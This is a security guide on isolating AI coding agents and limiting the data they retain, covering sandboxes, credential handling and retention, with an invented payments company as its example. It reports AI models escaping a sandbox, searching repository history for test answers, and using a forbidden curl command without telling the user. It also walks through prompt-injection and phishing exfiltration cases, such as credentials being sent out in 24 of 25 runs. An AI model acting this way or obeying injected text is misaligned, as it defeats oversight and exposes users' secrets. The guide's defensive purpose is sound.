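# Isolating tool-using AI agents and limiting the data they leave behind

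## What a tool-using agent can reach and what it leaves behind

An AI agent is a language model running in a loop. The model chooses an action, a tool carries it out, and the model reads the result before choosing again. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) uses the programmer Simon Willison's definition, in which an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code read and edit files, run shell commands and install packages, often for long stretches with little supervision.

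An agent can do damage that a plain chatbot cannot, because it can use the files, passwords and network connections of the machine it runs on. It also leaves copies of what it reads in various places. Securing an agent involves two tasks that interfere with each other: isolation, which limits what the agent can reach, and retention control, which limits where the copies are stored and for how long.

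The running example is an invented payments company whose 40 developers all use a coding agent on their laptops. The company has a zero data retention (ZDR) agreement with its model provider, which agrees not to store prompts or responses after returning the response, subject to stated exceptions. The company has also promised the online shops it serves that it will delete their data within 30 days, with no exception for copies an agent made.

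### One bug fix, step by step

Suppose one of the developers asks the agent why refunds fail for a particular shop, and pastes in a few lines of the production log that contain a shopper's name and payment reference. The *harness* is the program around the model that sends it context, runs its tool calls and enforces permissions. It starts a message list with the prompt, its standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools and any memory from earlier sessions.

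The harness sends the list to the provider, which returns a structured request for a tool call, such as opening the file that handles refunds. The harness runs the tool, appends the output to the list and sends the longer list back. The next reply might be a request to run the test suite, which fails because a package is missing, and the one after that might be a request for the package's web page. The loop stops when the model signals that the task is complete or when the harness reaches its step limit. Pirch and colleagues describe this loop as an algorithm for OpenClaw-type assistants, which are open-source agents that can install new skills for themselves. Coding agents run the same loop, usually in more tightly controlled environments.

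An agent session leaves copies of its data in several places. On the laptop, the harness usually keeps a *transcript*, a stored record of the session's prompts, model output, tool calls and tool results. It may also send *telemetry* (usage, error and event data) to its vendor or to a collector that the company runs. The provider may keep data as *application state*, which features such as file upload need to work, or in an *abuse monitoring log*, which it uses to detect misuse. Tools can receive data too. An *MCP server* is a program that offers tools or data to the agent through the Model Context Protocol, and a remote one may belong to a third party.

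| Step | What the agent can reach | Copies that result |
|---|---|---|
| Developer writes the prompt | Pasted text, standing instructions, saved memory | Prompt in the transcript |
| Harness reads files into context | Any file the developer's account can open | File contents in the message list and transcript |
| Harness calls the provider | The provider's service | The whole message list on the provider's servers, at least until the reply is ready |
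| Model requests a tool call | Every tool on offer, including MCP servers | The request in the transcript; its arguments with whoever runs the tool |
| Command runs | Files, credentials, processes and networks open to the shell | New files, caches, build output, and whatever the command sends out |
| Result returns | Nothing new, though its text can steer the next action | Output in the transcript, and at the provider with the next call |

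The middle column describes an agent with no isolation. A *sandbox*, an execution environment that limits which files, processes and networks the agent's code can reach, narrows most of those entries. *Egress control* restricts outbound connections through rules enforced outside the model, often with an *allowlist*, which permits listed destinations and blocks all others.

This plain form of the loop never removes anything from the message list, and it sends the whole list to the provider with every model call. If the fix takes 30 tool calls, the provider receives the shopper's name 31 times. The developer sees only part of this traffic. Pirch and colleagues point out that sensitive data may appear in intermediate messages that never reach the user's screen, so the final summary is poor evidence of which data the session handled.

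### Three sources of harm

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, an engineering account from May 2026, divides the risks of agents into user misuse, model misbehaviour and external attack.

User misuse can be malicious or careless. A developer might tell the agent to skip an annoying check or run a destructive command that he does not understand. Models refuse some of these requests. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026) reports that the small model Claude Haiku 5.5 refused 84.3% of malicious requests in tests with Claude Code. Refusals are less reliable when an attacker persists. SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks* reports that single hostile prompts against OpenAI's GPT-5.4 succeeded 2.7% of the time, while attacks spread over a conversation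 succeeded 24.7% of the time. A careless request, such as "clear out the old logs", gives the model no reason to refuse.

Model misbehaviour is harmful action that nobody asked for. Anthropic reports that Claude models have escaped a sandbox to finish a task, and have searched a repository's history for the answers to a coding test. It believes that more capable models make fewer mistakes but find more ways around restrictions. Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 describes a small example. A near-final version of the model could not open a website with the approved tool, so it used the command-line program curl, which its instructions forbade for that purpose. The model did not tell the user.

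Fewer than 0.01% of the completions that Anthropic monitored included attempts to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions. If the payments company's developers generate 20,000 completions a day, that rate means fewer than two a day would include such attempts. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) describes the successor model as much less likely than recent ones to act outside its boundaries. Gaps in those boundaries can still have serious consequences. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* recounts how Claude models reached the internet during tests and gained unauthorized access to the real systems of three organizations.

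External attackers may target the harness or its network proxy by conventional means, or they may use *prompt injection*, which is text that makes the model follow the attacker's instructions. The text may reach the model as data, or a deceived user may paste it in. Chhabra, Datta and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic AI Security*, call the attack indirect when the instructions are in outside material such as a web page, and direct when they are in the prompt itself. The user can be the victim of a direct attack, although their survey treats the user as the attacker. In February 2026 a researcher at Anthropic phished a colleague into running a ready-made prompt that looked like routine set-up work. One step told Claude to read the file holding the colleague's Amazon cloud credentials and post the contents to an outside address, and Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs.

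Model-level defences could do little in that case, because the instruction really did come from the user. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 5.5* now lists pasted text in user messages among the behavioural differences from Opus 5 that developers may need to handle.

A boundary in the environment works regardless of who or what prompted the harmful action. If the cloud credentials never enter the sandbox, a careless developer, an overeager model or a phisher cannot extract them from it. One way to keep them out is a *credential broker*, a service outside the sandbox that holds the real secret and either uses it on the agent's behalf or issues a short-lived substitute.

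### Private data, untrusted content and a way out

Indirect injection can lead to data theft only if the agent can access private data, reads text that an attacker could have written, and has a channel through which data can leave. Anthropic makes a similar point in the Opus 5 card, saying that injection is especially dangerous where a model can both see private data and act for the user.

The refund bug involves all three. The log lines and the company's source code are private. The package's web page is untrusted, and a hidden paragraph on it might tell the agent to append the contents of a configuration file to a download address. The laptop's open network connection would let the agent request that address and send the file's contents with it. This particular theft fails if any one of the three is missing. Without access to secrets, the agent has nothing worth sending. If it reads nothing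 from outside, it receives no hostile instruction unless a deceived developer pastes one in. If it has secrets and reads outside content but cannot connect anywhere, it can still be fooled, but it cannot send the data out.

The combination is hard to make safe inside the model because all input arrives in the same list. Pirch and colleagues examined four OpenClaw-style agents and found that all of them fed trusted and untrusted data into one shared context. They also note that later text can override a written instruction to ignore suspicious text, because that instruction is itself only text. The EchoLeak attack of 2025 worked similarly. According to Chhabra and colleagues, emails with engineered prompts could make Microsoft Copilot send out sensitive data without any action by the user.

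Data can leave through a connection that looks harmless. Anthropic's desktop agent, Claude Cowork, could connect only to approved addresses, including Anthropic's own service, which it needs to work. An outside researcher showed that a malicious file in the user's folder could carry hidden instructions and the attacker's access key. Claude then read other files in the folder and uploaded them to the attacker's Anthropic account. Anthropic concluded that every function reachable through an approved domain is open to attack.

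Cutting the outbound channel prevents data theft but not other damage. An injected instruction can still make the agent delete a database or add a flaw to the refund code, because neither requires a connection to the attacker.

### How far resistance in the model goes

Models have become much harder to fool with prompt injections. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, one strong attack succeeded against that model 4.7% of the time in a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan, and 100 attempts raised the rate to 63%. For Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic reported success rates of about 0.1% on single attempts and 5 to 6% after 100 adaptive attempts, in which the attacker adjusts to earlier failures.

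Anthropic has since retired the benchmark behind the Opus 4.7 figures because its models scored too close to perfect for the results to distinguish them. The replacement has 28 new scenarios and 1,130 attacks from a public competition, so the old and new figures can't be compared directly. Anthropic reports that on the new test, attacks succeeded against Opus 5 in 0.2% of single attempts and 2.0% of the time within 15 attempts, compared with 3.1% and 20.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. These are a vendor's own comparisons, though Anthropic tested its models without their additional safeguards.

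Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* now publishes independent results for each model and keeps the test items private so that they stay out of training data. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports the tracker's results for 15 attacks as 2.3% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, with Anthropic's models close behind, and 94.3% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, whose weights anyone can download. Models from the same vendor also differ. Help Net Security reports that Haiku 5.5 was less resistant than larger Anthropic models on a Gray Swan benchmark. This matters to a company whose harness sends routine work to a cheaper model.

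For a coding agent, the most useful measurement in the Opus 5 card comes from a test in which an automated attacker, tuned on earlier models, had 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios. Only 0.56% of the attempts succeeded, but 13 of the 40 scenarios had at least one success. Adding probes, which inspect tool results before the model acts on them, reduced this to 0.18% of attempts and 4 scenarios.

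If every attempt had the same independent chance *p* of success, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts would be 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. With *p* = 0.0056 and *k* = 200, that is about 67%, or 27 scenarios out of 40. The actual count was 13, so the successes were concentrated in about a third of the scenarios, and the rest held through all 200 attempts. The payments company cannot tell from the average success rate which kind of scenario its own set-up resembles.

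Anthropic says this test deliberately favors the attacker, because real attackers rarely know the target deployment and they risk detection with each attempt. That reasoning is fair for an attack aimed at one company, but Anthropic also notes in the same card that a single payload on a public page can compromise any agent that reads it, without any targeting.

With Anthropic's *auto mode*, which pairs the probes with a classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls, no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports this alongside OpenAI's admission that the problem may never be fully solved. A zero result covers only the attacks that were tried, and Heaton (2026), in *The safety number that was zero until someone tried*, describes how quickly one such result stopped holding. A firm commissioned by Anthropic ran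 72 scenarios ten times each against auto mode in Claude Code and recorded no successful attacks. Even if those 720 runs were independent, the true success rate could still be as high as about 0.4% by the usual statistical rule of thumb (three divided by the number of runs), and that limit would apply only to attacks of the same kind.

The security researcher Johann Rehberger then built a different kind of attack, which succeeded in roughly 60 to 80% of a small sample. His website refused the agent's normal request for a page, so the agent tried again with a command-line tool and received a ZIP archive. It unpacked the archive, declined to run the program inside and wrote its own short script. But it ran that script in the unpacked folder, where the attacker had put a file with the name of a standard system component, and the script loaded that file. The model had not been given any harmful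 instructions, so a filter looking for them would have had little to detect.

Human approval is a weak safeguard, since Anthropic found that Claude Code users approved roughly 93% of permission prompts. The payments company should want better models because they make successful attacks rarer. But the damage a successful attack can do depends on what the agent can reach, which is why Cisco's researchers, in the study that SC Media reports, want the security perimeter outside the model.

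### How isolation and retention affect each other

Stronger isolation can leave investigators with less evidence, so a company that isolates its agents has to arrange for records to be exported. Claude Cowork first ran inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system, and corporate security teams found that their software could not monitor what happened inside it. Anthropic lets administrators export event logs afterwards, but concedes that this is no substitute for live monitoring.

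Those records need to be detailed. Anthropic warns that when a poisoned tool result leads an agent to send data away, the log shows only a successful, authorized call. To learn why the agent made the call, an investigator needs the transcript, which includes the text the agent had just read. The transcript is also worth stealing, because it holds the shopper's name, the source code and any password that a command happened to print.

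Stored state can itself carry an attack. Agents increasingly load material from earlier sessions, including saved memory, project instruction files such as CLAUDE.md, the working folder, and the state directories of scheduled jobs. An injection in any of these is loaded again every time the agent starts. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, counted poisoned memory among four attacks on agents that research teams demonstrated within ten days in July. Even an investigator's notes can carry an attack. When Anthropic's staff shared the working phishing prompt on their internal Slack, somebody pointed out that some of the company's agents read Slack, so the team added a marker string to detect whether an agent had picked up the prompt.

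Suppose the package page did carry a hidden instruction, and on day 45 a shop asks the payments company why its refund records have appeared elsewhere. If the company deleted the developer's transcript on day 30, as it promised, it may be unable to say what happened. If the transcript is still on the laptop, the company can investigate, but it should have deleted the shopper's name 15 days earlier. The ZDR agreement doesn't help in either case, because it covers the provider's copy, not the company's own transcript.

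## Choosing and configuring the sandbox

A sandbox limits the damage an agent can do. It also reduces the number of copies the company must later delete, because a file the agent cannot open never enters the transcript or reaches the provider. Anthropic notes that files the agent does read go to the provider with or without a sandbox.

### How each type of isolation works

Programs open files, start processes and make connections through *system calls*, which are requests to the kernel, the core of the operating system. The types of isolation differ mainly in which kernel handles the agent's calls and how much of the host machine that kernel can reach.

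An operating-system sandbox runs the agent's commands directly on the developer's laptop, under the developer's own account, and has the host kernel refuse some of their requests. On macOS, Seatbelt attaches a profile of permitted and forbidden operations to a process. On Linux, bubblewrap uses *namespaces*, which give a process its own view of the file system, the process list and the network. Landlock, another Linux feature, lets a process give up some of its rights to files, and neither that process nor its children can get them back. Seccomp filters system calls by type but cannot inspect the file path in a call. It therefore cannot confine writes to one folder, so products pair it with another mechanism. OpenAI's coding agent Codex uses bubblewrap and seccomp on Linux, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*.

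A container also relies on the host's kernel and namespaces, but it has its own system files. An operating-system sandbox typically starts with access to the whole laptop and restricts it, so a forgotten rule can leave a folder readable. A container can reach a host folder only if somebody mounts it, making it available inside the container.

gVisor places a second kernel, an ordinary program written in the language Go, between a container and the host. Hostile code has to break gVisor first and then attack the host kernel through the smaller set of calls that gVisor itself makes. A virtual machine runs a complete kernel of its own, and a *hypervisor* separates it from the host. MicroVMs such as Firecracker are stripped-down virtual machines that start faster.

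| Isolation | Shared with the host | Start-up | Common compatibility problems | Exposed if the boundary fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating-system sandbox | Kernel, user account, installed tools, all files not denied | Almost immediate | Docker, some sign-in and network tools | Everything the developer's account can reach |
| Container | Kernel, mounted folders | Short once the image exists | Tools that need a full system or start their own sandbox | The host and its other containers |
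| Container with gVisor | Mounted folders; host kernel only through gVisor | Similar to a container | Linux only; programs that use unsupported system calls | The host, if the attacker also defeats its kernel |
| Virtual machine | Hardware, hypervisor, mounted folders | Longest, because a whole system boots | Host devices, local services, security software on the host | The host, if the hypervisor fails |

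The start-up column is only a ranking. Anthropic describes its native sandbox as low-latency compared with starting a container or booting a full virtual machine, but gives no times. Google's *Sandboxing in Gemini CLI* calls container overhead minimal after the first build. A company that cares about differences of a few seconds should time its own test suite in each sandbox.

Compatibility often determines the choice of sandbox. According to Anthropic, Docker does not work inside Claude Code's sandbox, and neither does Git over SSH on a Mac. Ubuntu 24.04 and later prevent bubblewrap from creating the namespaces it needs until an administrator adds a security profile. Inside an unprivileged container, bubblewrap runs only in a weaker mode, which Anthropic recommends only if the outer container already provides the isolation.

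Researchers have found that some models can escape from containers with faulty configurations or unpatched flaws. Anthropic's own failures, however, came from the code it had written around standard components. Its hypervisors, gVisor and seccomp filters worked, but its custom network proxy let a customer's files through. A company that uses a standard mechanism should therefore spend most of its review time on its own mounts, scripts and exceptions.

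### Setting the limits, in order

The first step is to choose the folder the agent may write to. It should be a checkout of one repository, never the whole home directory. Claude Code's sandbox lets commands write to the working directory, a temporary directory and any folders the developer adds.

Some files inside the workspace still need protection because other programs will run them later. A Git hook, for example, is a script that Git runs automatically at events such as a commit. If a command in the sandbox could rewrite a hook, the developer's next commit would run the new script outside the sandbox. Claude Code denies writes to Git hooks, shell startup files, editor settings and its own configuration, and granting write access to the folder does not change this. Codex makes the whole `.git` folder read-only, so even an ordinary commit may need approval.

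Anthropic's separate sandbox runtime, a beta program, can put the entire harness inside Seatbelt or bubblewrap. On Linux, it builds its list of protected files at launch, so the list does not cover a repository the agent clones during the session.

The next step is to hide the home directory. By default, commands in Claude Code's sandbox can read almost the entire computer, including files that hold credentials. On a payments developer's laptop, they could also read downloaded customer exports and the transcripts of earlier sessions. The setting `permissions.blockReadsOutsideWorkingDirectories` blocks commands from reading the home directory and other places that hold user files. An administrator can instead deny access to the home directory with `denyRead` and allow the project folder again, since the rule for the narrower path takes precedence.

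`denyRead` restricts only shell commands. Claude's built-in Read tool runs outside the sandbox and follows the permission rules, so the company also needs a deny rule for that tool. OpenAI's Codex has similar controls, which let administrators use profiles to make chosen paths or patterns unreadable. Some programming tools are in the home directory, so the company will probably have to make a few of their folders readable again.

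Reference material is best mounted read-only. For the refund bug, the agent needs to change the source code, but it only needs to read the interface specifications and the cache of approved packages. Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent, mounts extra folders read-only by default. Claude Cowork also offers a mode that lets the agent read and write files but not delete them. That mode limits accidental loss, though the agent may still be able to overwrite a file's contents.

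A program that checks paths should follow Anthropic's rule of resolving symbolic links first and then checking where they lead. A symbolic link is a file that points to another location. If the repository contains a link called `fixtures` that points to the developer's home directory, a program that checks only the written path will find a name inside the workspace and approve it, and the agent will then read the home directory.

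Symbolic links can also make an administrator's own rules fail. On macOS, `/tmp` is a link to `/private/tmp`, and Seatbelt checks the resolved path, so a rule for the sandbox runtime has to name `/private/tmp`. With a home-made checker, another process can change the link after the check and before the file opens. Kernel-enforced sandboxes avoid this by applying the restriction when the file opens.

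The next step is to limit processes and resources. File rules don't stop a runaway test from filling the laptop's memory or starting thousands of processes, and neither Seatbelt nor bubblewrap caps memory or processor time. Linux control groups do, and Docker exposes them through the options `--memory`, `--cpus` and `--pids-limit`. The company might start by limiting each job to 8 GB of memory, four processor cores, 500 processes and one hour, then adjust the limits after a week of normal use. The commands should also have their own process list and run as an ordinary user. On Linux and macOS, Claude Code won't start as root, the administrator account, if the user has turned off its permission prompts.

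The sandbox should not have access to Docker's control socket, which programs use to send Docker commands. Anthropic warns that access to this socket effectively means access to the host. Google's instructions for starting sandboxes from a Gemini CLI that already runs in a container nevertheless involve mounting the host's Docker socket in that container, so that the CLI can start other containers beside it. The CLI's container then gives the host little protection if the CLI is compromised.

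The last step is to dispose of the environment when the task ends. On claude.ai, for example, the file system behind code execution lasts for one session. Disposal removes leftover customer data and any poisoned file that a later session might load, but it does not undo changes to a mounted folder, so someone still has to review those changes. Some sandboxes also leave traces on the host. Gemini CLI's native Windows sandbox marks the files it is allowed to write to as low-integrity, and they keep that mark after the session ends.

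### Running the harness inside or outside the boundary

Claude Code's built-in sandbox covers shell commands and the processes they start. The harness, the file and web tools, local MCP servers and *hooks* (commands the harness runs automatically at set points in a session) run outside it. The harness therefore has the developer's full access, and it determines whether each command runs in the sandbox.

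When a command fails in the sandbox, Claude may retry it outside. Depending on the permission mode, the developer sees a prompt, a classifier decides, or the command runs without review. A standing rule that allows curl also allows Claude to retry curl outside the sandbox without a prompt. A developer who added the rule to avoid routine prompts may not expect this.

Permanently excluding a command from the sandbox can give the agent broader access. For example, Docker does not work in the sandbox, so a developer might exclude `docker compose`, which starts containers described in a project file. The agent can edit that file inside the workspace and then run the command outside the sandbox with the developer's full access.

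The first version of Claude Cowork ran the harness inside the virtual machine as an ordinary user. No process outside the virtual machine could grant an exception, so neither prompt injection nor user fatigue could lead to one. But any failure while the virtual machine was starting made the product unusable. Anthropic then moved the harness out and kept code execution inside. It says the change had minimal security impact because the virtual machine still restricts that code. This is reasonable for commands the model writes, but a flaw in the harness would now expose the host. Anthropic also moved local MCP servers out, and these now run like any other software the user installs.

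Researchers have criticised designs in which the checks and the agent share privileges. Pirch and colleagues found that all four OpenClaw-style agents they tested enforced file access at the same privilege level as the code that processes untrusted input. In *AgentKernel*, Zou, Guo and colleagues (2026) object to governance tools that run in the same process as the agent. They argue that such a tool can inspect a call's parameters, but a child process started by the call may do more than those parameters suggested. Their comparison with existing products isn't neutral, because they are proposing a rival system, but the point about child processes holds. It is the main reason to have the operating system enforce the limits while a command runs.

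Running the harness inside the sandbox also puts its login for the model provider at risk. OpenAI warns that if Codex runs with full access in a development container, a malicious project can steal anything in the container, including the Codex credentials. Secrets need to be stored outside the sandbox wherever the harness runs.

On a laptop, the company can take the power to grant most exceptions away from the model and the repository. These managed settings, which an administrator delivers to every machine, do that for Claude Code:

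```json
{
  "sandbox": {
    "enabled": true,
    "failIfUnavailable": true,
    "allowUnsandboxedCommands": false
  },
  "permissions": {
    "blockReadsOutsideWorkingDirectories": true
  }
}
```

Without `failIfUnavailable`, Claude Code runs commands unprotected when the sandbox cannot start, for example because bubblewrap is missing. Setting `allowUnsandboxedCommands` to false stops Claude Code from retrying commands outside the sandbox. Setting it to false in managed settings also makes recent versions ignore repository settings that would loosen the sandbox.

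Developers can still exclude commands from the sandbox or add writable folders in their personal settings, and commands they type at Claude Code's shell prompt usually run outside the sandbox. The configuration restrains the agent and hostile repositories, but it won't stop a developer determined to get around it.

### What approvals add

Many exceptions require asking the developer for permission. Anthropic found that users approved roughly 93% of permission prompts, which suggests that few of these prompts change the outcome. The figure does not show how many dangerous requests were approved. If 10 of 1,000 prompts are dangerous, a reviewer who refuses all 10 and 60 harmless ones has the same 93% approval rate as one who approves all 10 and refuses 70 harmless ones.

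Besides citing this number, Anthropic says that approval fatigue appeared within weeks of launch and that users pay less attention to each prompt as they see more of them. Its usage data also show that experienced users auto-approve about twice as often as new users but interrupt the agent more. They seem to watch for the agent going off track, which is harder when its commands are complicated or several agents run at once.

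Anthropic reports that adding the operating-system sandbox cut permission prompts by 84%. With fewer interruptions, developers may read the remaining prompts more carefully, but the figure doesn't measure that or how many attacks the sandbox stopped.

The third figure concerns Claude Code's auto mode, whose classifier catches roughly 83% of overeager actions (steps the model takes on its own initiative) before they run. If the company's agents attempted 100 such actions in a month, about 17 would go ahead. The 83% doesn't measure how often the classifier stops a deliberate attack. The classifier also blocks about 0.4% of harmless commands, or 40 a day for a company whose agents issue 10,000. Anthropic describes auto mode as one layer of defence inside a sandbox, not a replacement for one.

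All three are company figures, and the payments company should not assume that its developers and tasks would produce the same rates. But they support using the sandbox for routine work and saving human attention for the few requests that would cross its boundary. OpenAI says it uses Codex internally in much the same way, with a sandbox around everyday work and a review for riskier actions. Codex can also send requests for those actions to a reviewing agent. If the review fails or times out, the action does not go ahead.

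### What the products do by default

The products' defaults differ enough that an auditor learns very little from the statement "we use a sandboxed coding agent." The table describes the products as their vendors documented them between June and October 2026.

| Product | Isolation by default | Files | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code on a laptop | Off | Once on: reads almost everywhere, writes to the project and a temporary folder | Once on: no hosts until someone approves them |
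| Codex on a laptop | On | Writes to the workspace and temporary folders; `.git` and `.codex` read-only | Off |
| Gemini CLI on a Mac | Off unless the user enables it | With the default Seatbelt profile: broad reads, writes to the project | Open |
| Codex cloud | OpenAI-managed container | A clone of the repository, with no access to the user's machine | On during set-up, then off |
| Claude Code cloud session | Anthropic-managed virtual machine | A copy of the repository | Default allowlist |

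By default, Claude Code has permission prompts but no sandbox. The sandbox is not available on native Windows, so developers have to run Claude Code inside Windows Subsystem for Linux 2 (WSL2), a Linux environment, to use it. Codex has a native Windows sandbox. It recommends read-only mode in folders without version control, where a bad edit is harder to undo. Selecting `:danger-full-access`, one of the built-in profiles in OpenAI's *Permissions*, lifts Codex's local restrictions.

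Gemini CLI's default Seatbelt profile would protect the payments company poorly. It stops commands from writing outside the project, but they could still read a credentials file and send it anywhere. The `strict-proxied` profile restricts reads and sends network traffic through a proxy. Google also documents a newer form of isolation for individual tools, but its default is unclear, so an administrator should set `security.toolSandboxing` explicitly.

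Gemini CLI stopped serving consumer accounts on June 18, 2026, according to Google's *Gemini Code Assist consumer accounts*, which directs those users to the Antigravity products. Business subscriptions continue. A team that switches should check Antigravity's default settings.

Codex cloud starts with a set-up phase that can use the network and stored secrets to install packages. The service then removes the secrets, and the agent works offline unless the customer enables internet access. If the refund agent is offline and finds a package missing halfway through, it cannot download the package, so the team has to list the project's packages in advance.

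### Project settings that ran before anyone agreed

Between mid-2025 and January 2026, outside researchers reported several vulnerabilities in Claude Code. Three of them let code run before the user had consented to anything.

In the most direct case, a developer clones a repository to review a proposed change, and an attacker has defined a hook in the repository's `.claude/settings.json` file. Claude Code read the project's settings during startup, before it asked "Do you trust this folder?", so the hook had already run when the developer saw the question.

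No prompt injection was involved, so a model more resistant to it would not have helped. The shell sandbox would not have helped either, because hooks run outside it. A container or virtual machine around the whole harness would have confined the hook to whatever was inside.

Anthropic fixed all three flaws by not reading or running project configuration until the user accepts the trust prompt. It advises other developers to treat opening a project, loading its configuration and listening for local connections as warily as they would a request from the internet.

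Codex also ignores a project's configuration, hooks and rules until the user trusts the project. Even then, as OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration* explains, the project cannot change certain settings, such as the model provider's address. If it could, a hostile repository could send the developer's prompts and login to an attacker's server.

Gemini CLI has an equivalent check, but it is disabled by default, according to Google's *Trusted Folders*. That default matters more because a project's `.gemini` folder can contain its own sandbox profile or container recipe, as Google's *Gemini CLI configuration* notes. A company that uses Gemini CLI should turn the check on and review changes to those files as carefully as changes to code.

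The fix corrected the order of events, but the trust question is still a permission prompt. A developer who clones repositories every day may accept it without reading it, and the project's hooks then run with the developer's full access.

### A choice for the payments company

For everyday work on the company's own repositories, the 40 laptops should use an operating-system sandbox, enabled through managed settings, with the home directory hidden. It starts quickly, works with most of the tools already on the machine, and is the only form of isolation that Claude Code can enforce by itself. A developer is present and can usually judge a shell command. Because the file tools and MCP servers run outside the sandbox, the company also needs deny rules for the Read tool and a short list of approved servers. If the boundary fails, the attacker gets whatever the developer's account can reach, so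 production credentials should not be on these laptops.

Laptop work needs a stronger boundary when the developer opens an unfamiliar repository and has little basis for answering the trust question. It also needs one when a task requires Docker, since excluding Docker from the sandbox would give the agent a way out. Both kinds of work can run in a local microVM with the harness inside. Docker, which sells one such microVM, claims there is no path back to the host because each sandbox has its own kernel and Docker Engine. Even so, the microVM does not protect a project folder that the developer mounts as writable.

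Unattended jobs, such as a nightly run that updates packages and fixes any tests the updates break, should each get a new virtual machine on the company's build servers. Nobody is there to answer a prompt or notice the agent straying from its task, and Anthropic says its shell sandbox alone is not sufficient for such runs. The agent also reads package pages and code written by strangers, so a separate kernel is worth the longer startup. A one-minute boot hardly matters for an hour-long overnight job that no developer is waiting on.

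The harness should run inside the virtual machine on a copy of the repository, with resource limits and no way to request an exception. If the job needs something the sandbox blocks, it should fail and record the reason, and an engineer can change the configuration the next morning. When the job succeeds, it produces a patch for review, the company exports the logs it needs, and the build server deletes the machine. If the build servers cannot run virtual machines, containers with gVisor are the next best option. A vendor's cloud sessions would save the company this work, but they put a copy of the repository on the vendor's servers. If the repository contains any shop's data, the company would have to account for that copy under its 30-day deletion promise.

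## Keeping credentials away from the agent

To fix the refund bug, the agent may need to sign in to a code host, a package registry and the payments company's log service. Each login requires a secret, usually a *bearer* secret, which works for anyone who has a copy. The sandbox on the company's laptops hides the home directory, which holds many of these secrets. Other secrets reach the agent's commands in ways that file rules don't cover.

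### Where an agent finds secrets

| Place | What an agent may find there | First step |
|---|---|---|
| Environment variables | API keys, cloud tokens | Start the harness from a clean environment |
| Dotfiles such as `.env`, `.npmrc` and `.pypirc` | Database passwords, package registry tokens | Delete them from the checkout and deny reads elsewhere |
| Cloud and cluster files such as `~/.aws/credentials` and `~/.kube/config` | Access keys for cloud accounts and servers | Switch to temporary logins and deny reads |
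| System keychain | Saved passwords and login tokens | Block the commands that query it |
| SSH agent | Signatures made with the developer's keys | Keep its socket out of the sandbox |
| Git credential helpers and `~/.git-credentials` | Logins for code hosts | Remove saved logins the task does not need |
| Shell history | Keys that someone once typed into a command | Replace those keys, then clear the history |
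| MCP configuration | Static keys for tools and services | Use a sign-in flow or a broker |

An SSH agent is a background program, unrelated to AI, that holds private keys and signs login requests for other programs. A Git credential helper gives Git a saved login, and any command running under the developer's account can usually request the same login.

Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents* lists many of these files and warns that even read-only access to a code folder can expose credentials. Environment variables can expose credentials too. According to the survey *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), many agent frameworks tell developers to keep API keys in unencrypted environment variables, and programs normally inherit the variables of whatever started them. Jiangren's *Claude Code Sandboxing* reports that commands in Claude Code's sandbox also inherit the full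 environment, including tokens, unless configured otherwise. OpenAI's Codex has a filter that withholds variables with KEY, SECRET or TOKEN in their names, but it would miss a database password stored in `DATABASE_URL`.

More recently, credentials have also turned up in MCP configuration files. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) cites a survey that found 24,008 secrets in such files on public GitHub, of which 2,117 were valid. It also cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source MCP servers in which 53% relied on static keys or personal access tokens and only 8.5% used OAuth, a standard for giving programs limited tokens instead of passwords.

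Attackers already use coding agents to search for secrets. In the 2025 attack on Nx, a set of build tools, malicious package versions collected 2,349 credentials from 1,079 developer machines. Ganesan recounts that the malware used AI command-line tools it found on those machines to look for secrets.

### Anthropic's phishing exercise

In a February 2026 exercise at Anthropic, a phishing email asked an employee, in effect, to run something for a colleague. The employee's prompt told Claude to encode the contents of `~/.aws/credentials` and send them out. Claude sent the cloud credentials in 24 of 25 runs.

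Model-level defences depend on a mismatch between what the user wants and what the agent is doing. For example, a classifier can detect that a web page is telling the agent to upload a key when the user asked for a bug fix. Here the employee had supplied the instruction, so the action matched the request. Reading a credentials file and posting data to a server are also common steps in legitimate deployment work. Claude could not have known that the person behind the email was hostile, and Anthropic says a human contractor with the same script would have done the same.

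The 25 runs show that a model can carry out such a theft almost every time if the prompt is well made and the file is readable. All of them used the same prompt, so they don't measure how often phishing works in general. Anthropic concludes that only keeping the file out of reach or blocking the outbound request would have stopped the theft.

### The order of work

A company with 40 laptops should delete the unnecessary secrets on them before considering a credential broker. Some of the secrets will be unnecessary, and deleting those is quicker than protecting them.

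1. *Remove.* Nobody needs the production database password to fix refund code, so it should leave the laptop. The developer blog Arrange Act Assert describes a `sandbox.credentials` setting in Claude Code (version 2.1.187 and later) that denies reads of named files and clears chosen environment variables before each sandboxed command. This setting won't help with a key that somebody saved in the repository. Apache Magpie's *Secure agent setup* notes that Claude's own Read tool will bring such a key into the context.

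2. *Replace.* Deleting a file does not cancel the key inside it. If an agent may have read a key, or a developer has pasted it into a prompt, the company should issue a new one and cancel the old one. Where possible, the replacement should be a temporary login or a key that stays with a broker.

3. *Narrow.* Each remaining credential should cover one service and only the operations the task needs. Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026), in *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, recommend separate identities for reading and writing.

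4. *Shorten.* A credential for an hour's work should not last a quarter of a year.

5. *Make it revocable.* An administrator should be able to cancel one agent's access without locking the developer out of everything else.

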